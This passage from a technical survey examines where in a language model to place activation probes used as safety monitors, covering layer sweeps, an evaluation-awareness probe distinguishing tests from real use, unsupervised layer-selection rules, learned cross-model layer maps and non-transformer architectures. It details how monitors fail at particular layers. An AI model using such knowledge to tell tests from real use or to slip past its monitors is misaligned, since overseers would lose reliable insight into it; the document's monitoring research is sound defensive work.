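HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are transformers trained by self-supervised learning. On average, phonemes peak slightly earlier in them than in the Conformers. The study's closest match is between the transformer and Conformer versions of wav2vec 2.0, where phonemes peak at depths of 0.01 and 0.06, respectively, and the speaker's accent peaks at 0.28 and 0.32. Only the length of each sound peaks at clearly different depths, 0.42 and 0.76.

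So the training objective may explain much of the apparent effect of architecture. The training data and the layers before the first block could also contribute. Some speech models process sound with convolutions before it reaches the layers that Roll and colleagues probed, which could explain a peak at depth 0.

A concept's depth can differ even between models with the same architecture and a similar objective. The phoneme peak is at a relative depth of 0.25 in Whisper-large and 0.80 in Whisper-large-v2, so an engineer who assumed that a concept stays at the same relative depth in a new version could be wrong by more than half the network. Phonemes are not safety concepts, but this difference is a reason to repeat the sweep even when a new model has the same basic design.

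### A probe that works only in the first layers

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied one method to six language models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. At each layer, the probe's direction was the average difference between the two activations at the last token,

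v = (1/16) Σ_i [a(user prompt i) − a(evaluator prompt i)],

scaled to length 1. A prompt's score is the dot product of its last activation with v, so a higher score indicates real use.

On real conversations from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the probe's best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. The paper gives inconsistent locations for that layer in the five models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 families. One appendix places it at middle-to-end depth and another at early-to-middle depth. The sixth model fits neither description. Its AUROC was about 0.8 in the first few layers and close to 0.5 in the rest, so a monitor built on a middle layer would have been useless.

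The model the paper calls Nemotron3-49B is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, which isn't part of Nvidia's later Nemotron 3 family. Nvidia derived it from Llama-3.3-70B with an automated search that removed the attention step from some layers and changed the width of others, then trained it further. Heidari and colleagues suggest that this further training may have spread the signal over more of the prompt's tokens. The missing attention steps could also be the cause, because attention is how information reaches the last token, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

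Averaging the score over all tokens should recover a signal that has merely spread out, but this only partly worked. From the middle layers onwards, the AUROC on MASK was about 0.3, which means the probe could separate the two kinds of prompt but ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.7. However, the original sign was right on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks the researchers had used to determine which side of the threshold counted as a test, so no single sign works for all three.

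This could happen if the averaged score partly measures style. Suppose it rises with informality, and real conversations are less formal than mathematics problems but more formal than MASK's role-play. Real conversations would then score higher than mathematics problems and lower than MASK. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 at several layers of the Olmo models, so unstable signs aren't unique to Nemotron.

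The good result in Nemotron's first layers is also questionable. A chat model's prompt ends with the same formatting tokens each time, so before the first layer the last position has the same activation for every prompt. Any difference between prompts that the probe detects a few layers later must have arrived through attention. At that depth, the difference is more likely to reflect vocabulary, format or length than a judgement that the prompt is a test. Heidari and colleagues found that random directions scored about 0.5, but this control doesn't rule out that their direction picks up such surface features.

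Nguyen and colleagues studied the model from which Nvidia derived this one. Their probes also averaged over tokens and did best at layers 23 and 24 of 80, so activations in the middle of the original network distinguished tests from real use, at least on their data. Running the same 16 pairs through the original Llama would show whether Nvidia's changes or the different prompts caused the disagreement.

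A model's own statements can't show which layer is right either. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's score on 1,000 MASK prompts with another model's rating of how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, about the same as for a random direction. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no such awareness, so there was little variation for the probe to predict.

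### Predicting the layer from the output head

A method that predicted the best layer without labels would help with concepts like deception, where good examples are scarce. Billa's measure uses the logit lens, which applies the output head to an earlier layer. The score A(ℓ) is the share of prompts for which the logit lens's top token at layer ℓ is the correct answer.

Billa designed the measure to predict where *steering* works, that is, where adding a direction to the activations changes the model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For four of five groups of prompts, steering at the layer with the highest score had at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. For the fifth group, geography questions, steering at that layer had 0.1% of the best possible effect. In one demonstration, adding a "Paris" direction at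 layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while adding it at the middle layer had no effect.

The same experiments show why this isn't a good way to place a monitor. At the early layers, where the score was zero, a trained probe was already more than 93% accurate. Steering works only if the direction affects the tokens the model outputs, but a monitor can work without that effect.

Palit and colleagues' interventions on Gemma-2-2B support this distinction. They replaced the feed-forward steps with an approximation made of many separate features, then traced which ones contributed to the toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its score at layer 22 from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token always changed that token but moved the probe's score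 by just 0.7. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases. A measure based on the next token can therefore miss much of what a monitor detects.

Billa's measure also requires a correct answer that is one token long, which most safety concepts don't have. And it saves less work for a monitor than for steering. Finding the best steering layer by trial requires running the model again for each layer, and Billa estimates that the measure takes about 30 times less compute in a 32-layer model. For a probe, one run already provides the activations from every layer.

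### Predicting the layer from the shape of the activations

Another approach uses only the arrangement of the activations. *RankMe* estimates how many directions they use. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of activations and p_i is σ_i divided by their sum, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 10 and 1 give about 1.36, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Local intrinsic dimensionality instead estimates how many directions an activation's nearest neighbours spread out in.

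Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used these measures to choose layers in their seven video and multimodal models. The table gives the average loss compared with the best layer across 21 model-task combinations.

| Rule | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 1.43 |
| Final layer | 2.49 |
| Effective rank after standardising the activations | 3.99 |
| Lowest local dimensionality | 4.47 |
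| Highest local dimensionality | 9.97 |

Choosing a layer with RankMe did better than using the final layer in eight cases, the same in nine and worse in four, so RankMe's choice is a reasonable first guess. Choosing with the other measures did worse than using the final layer. Local dimensionality didn't correlate with performance in a consistent direction. In one model, its rank correlation across layers was 0.94 for recognising cooking activities and −0.66 for grouping videos of human actions.

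A rule that chooses a layer without using labels can find layers that preserve a lot of information in general, but not the layer that suits a particular concept. If an engineer labels the same conversations once for toxicity and once for truthfulness, the activations don't change, so the rule selects the same layer for both. If the two concepts are easiest to read at different layers, that choice is wrong for at least one of them.

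*Listening at the Right Layer* tests a rule for choosing layers in audio encoders that combines effective rank with how evenly the activations spread over all directions. It reports that the rule lowered the speech recognition error rate in 11 of 12 combinations of language and encoder. The paper recommends using the rule to find candidate layers, which still need validation. In another test, probes trained on a few labelled examples recovered 11 to 13 points compared with the final layer, so a small labelled set can be enough to improve on the default layer.

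Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues caution that their models differ in architecture, data and processing as well as objective, so we can't attribute the shape of a depth curve to the objective alone. The same caution applies to using these rules on a new kind of language model, because a rule that worked on one kind may have depended on something the new kind lacks.

### Carrying a probe over with a layer map

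An engineer without labels for the new model can also try to translate its activations into those of the old one and keep the old probe. The translation has to match the layers and convert the directions. The usual way to match layers is by relative depth. If the new model has N layers and the old one has M, this pairs the old model's layer ℓ with the new model's layer

⌊(N/M)·ℓ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Layer 12 of an old 32-layer model corresponds to layer 6 of a new 16-layer one.

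Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a small network learn the match instead. For each layer of the old model, it computes a set of weights over all layers of the new one. If these are 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for a four-layer model, the network adds up the four activations in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by a learned matrix W and applies a small correction. In matrix form,

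Z = α(X)XW and X̂ = Z + F(Z),

where X contains the new model's activations at the last token, one row per layer, α(X) contains the layer weights, F is the correction and X̂ is the estimate of the old model's activations. The weights can differ from prompt to prompt.

The researchers trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to eight billion parameters. Training used about 1,000 general conversations and no labels for the monitored concept, but it required running both models on the same prompts.

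The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but the weights for each old layer were spread over several adjacent new layers. Limiting each old layer to one new layer made the estimates clearly worse. When the two models had different numbers of layers, the match departed from relative depth around the middle of the network, where many engineers place their monitors. The pattern was less regular in pairs that included Gemma.

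Sudakov and colleagues tested the maps on a monitoring task using linear probes for hallucination, which predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question will be false. They applied the old model's probe to the translated activations. The table gives the average AUROC.

| New model compared with the old one | Relative depth | Learned layer map |
|---|---|---|
| About the same size | 0.646 | 0.683 |
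| Larger | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller | 0.664 | 0.693 |

Both columns use the same method for converting the directions, so the difference comes from matching the layers. The learned map improved the AUROC by 0.037 and 0.029 in two of the groups. When the new model was larger, the gain was only 0.004, less than the variation between training runs.

All these scores are modest for a monitor. Judging how much the translation loses requires comparing them with the scores of a probe fitted directly to the new model. Hallucination is also a difficult concept to transfer, because two models can learn different facts, and one may correctly answer a question that the other gets wrong. A concept that depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is dangerous, might transfer better.

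A layer map is most useful for choosing where to put a first monitor, while the engineer is still collecting labelled examples. Once some are available, the engineer can fit a new probe at every layer and compare each with the transferred probe on the same held-out prompts.

### State-space, hybrid, diffusion and looped models

The safety probes of McKenzie, Nguyen, Heidari and their colleagues all read activations from transformers, as do the learned layer maps, so their results don't show how well activation monitors work on other kinds of language model. Billa included two non-transformer models, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using ordinary attention. In both, the correct next token appeared in the logit lens only in the later layers, as in transformers. But Billa used simple completions that involved no safety concept, and didn't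 test steering on these models.

A layer sweep may not be enough for a state-space model such as Mamba, because a layer's output contains only the part of the running state that the matrix C reads. Suppose the state has two numbers, the first for the topic and the second for whether an earlier request was harmful. If C is (1, 0) at the current token, only the topic reaches the output. C depends on the input in Mamba, so a later token can still use the second number. A probe on the residual stream might miss the harmful request at this position, but a probe on the running state could detect it, so an engineer should test both.

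Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers, so layers at the same relative depth in two models may do different kinds of work. A sweep of a hybrid should record each layer's type, because the best layer may depend on how far it is from the previous attention layer.

An engineer monitoring a diffusion language model has to choose a denoising step as well as a layer. Early steps leave more time to intervene, but much of the text is still undetermined. A probe fitted to nearly finished text may also fail on the noisy activations of earlier steps, so its training data should include activations from the steps at which it will run.

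In a looped model, even relative depth becomes ambiguous. Suppose a model passes its activations through the same eight layers four times, making 32 steps. The fourth layer is always halfway through the group, but its relative depth in the full computation is 0.125 in the first loop (step 4) and 0.875 in the last (step 28). The layer's weights are the same in both loops, but its activations can be very different. An engineer would have to fit and test a separate probe for each combination of layer and loop, and check whether the monitor still works when the model uses fewer loops than usual.
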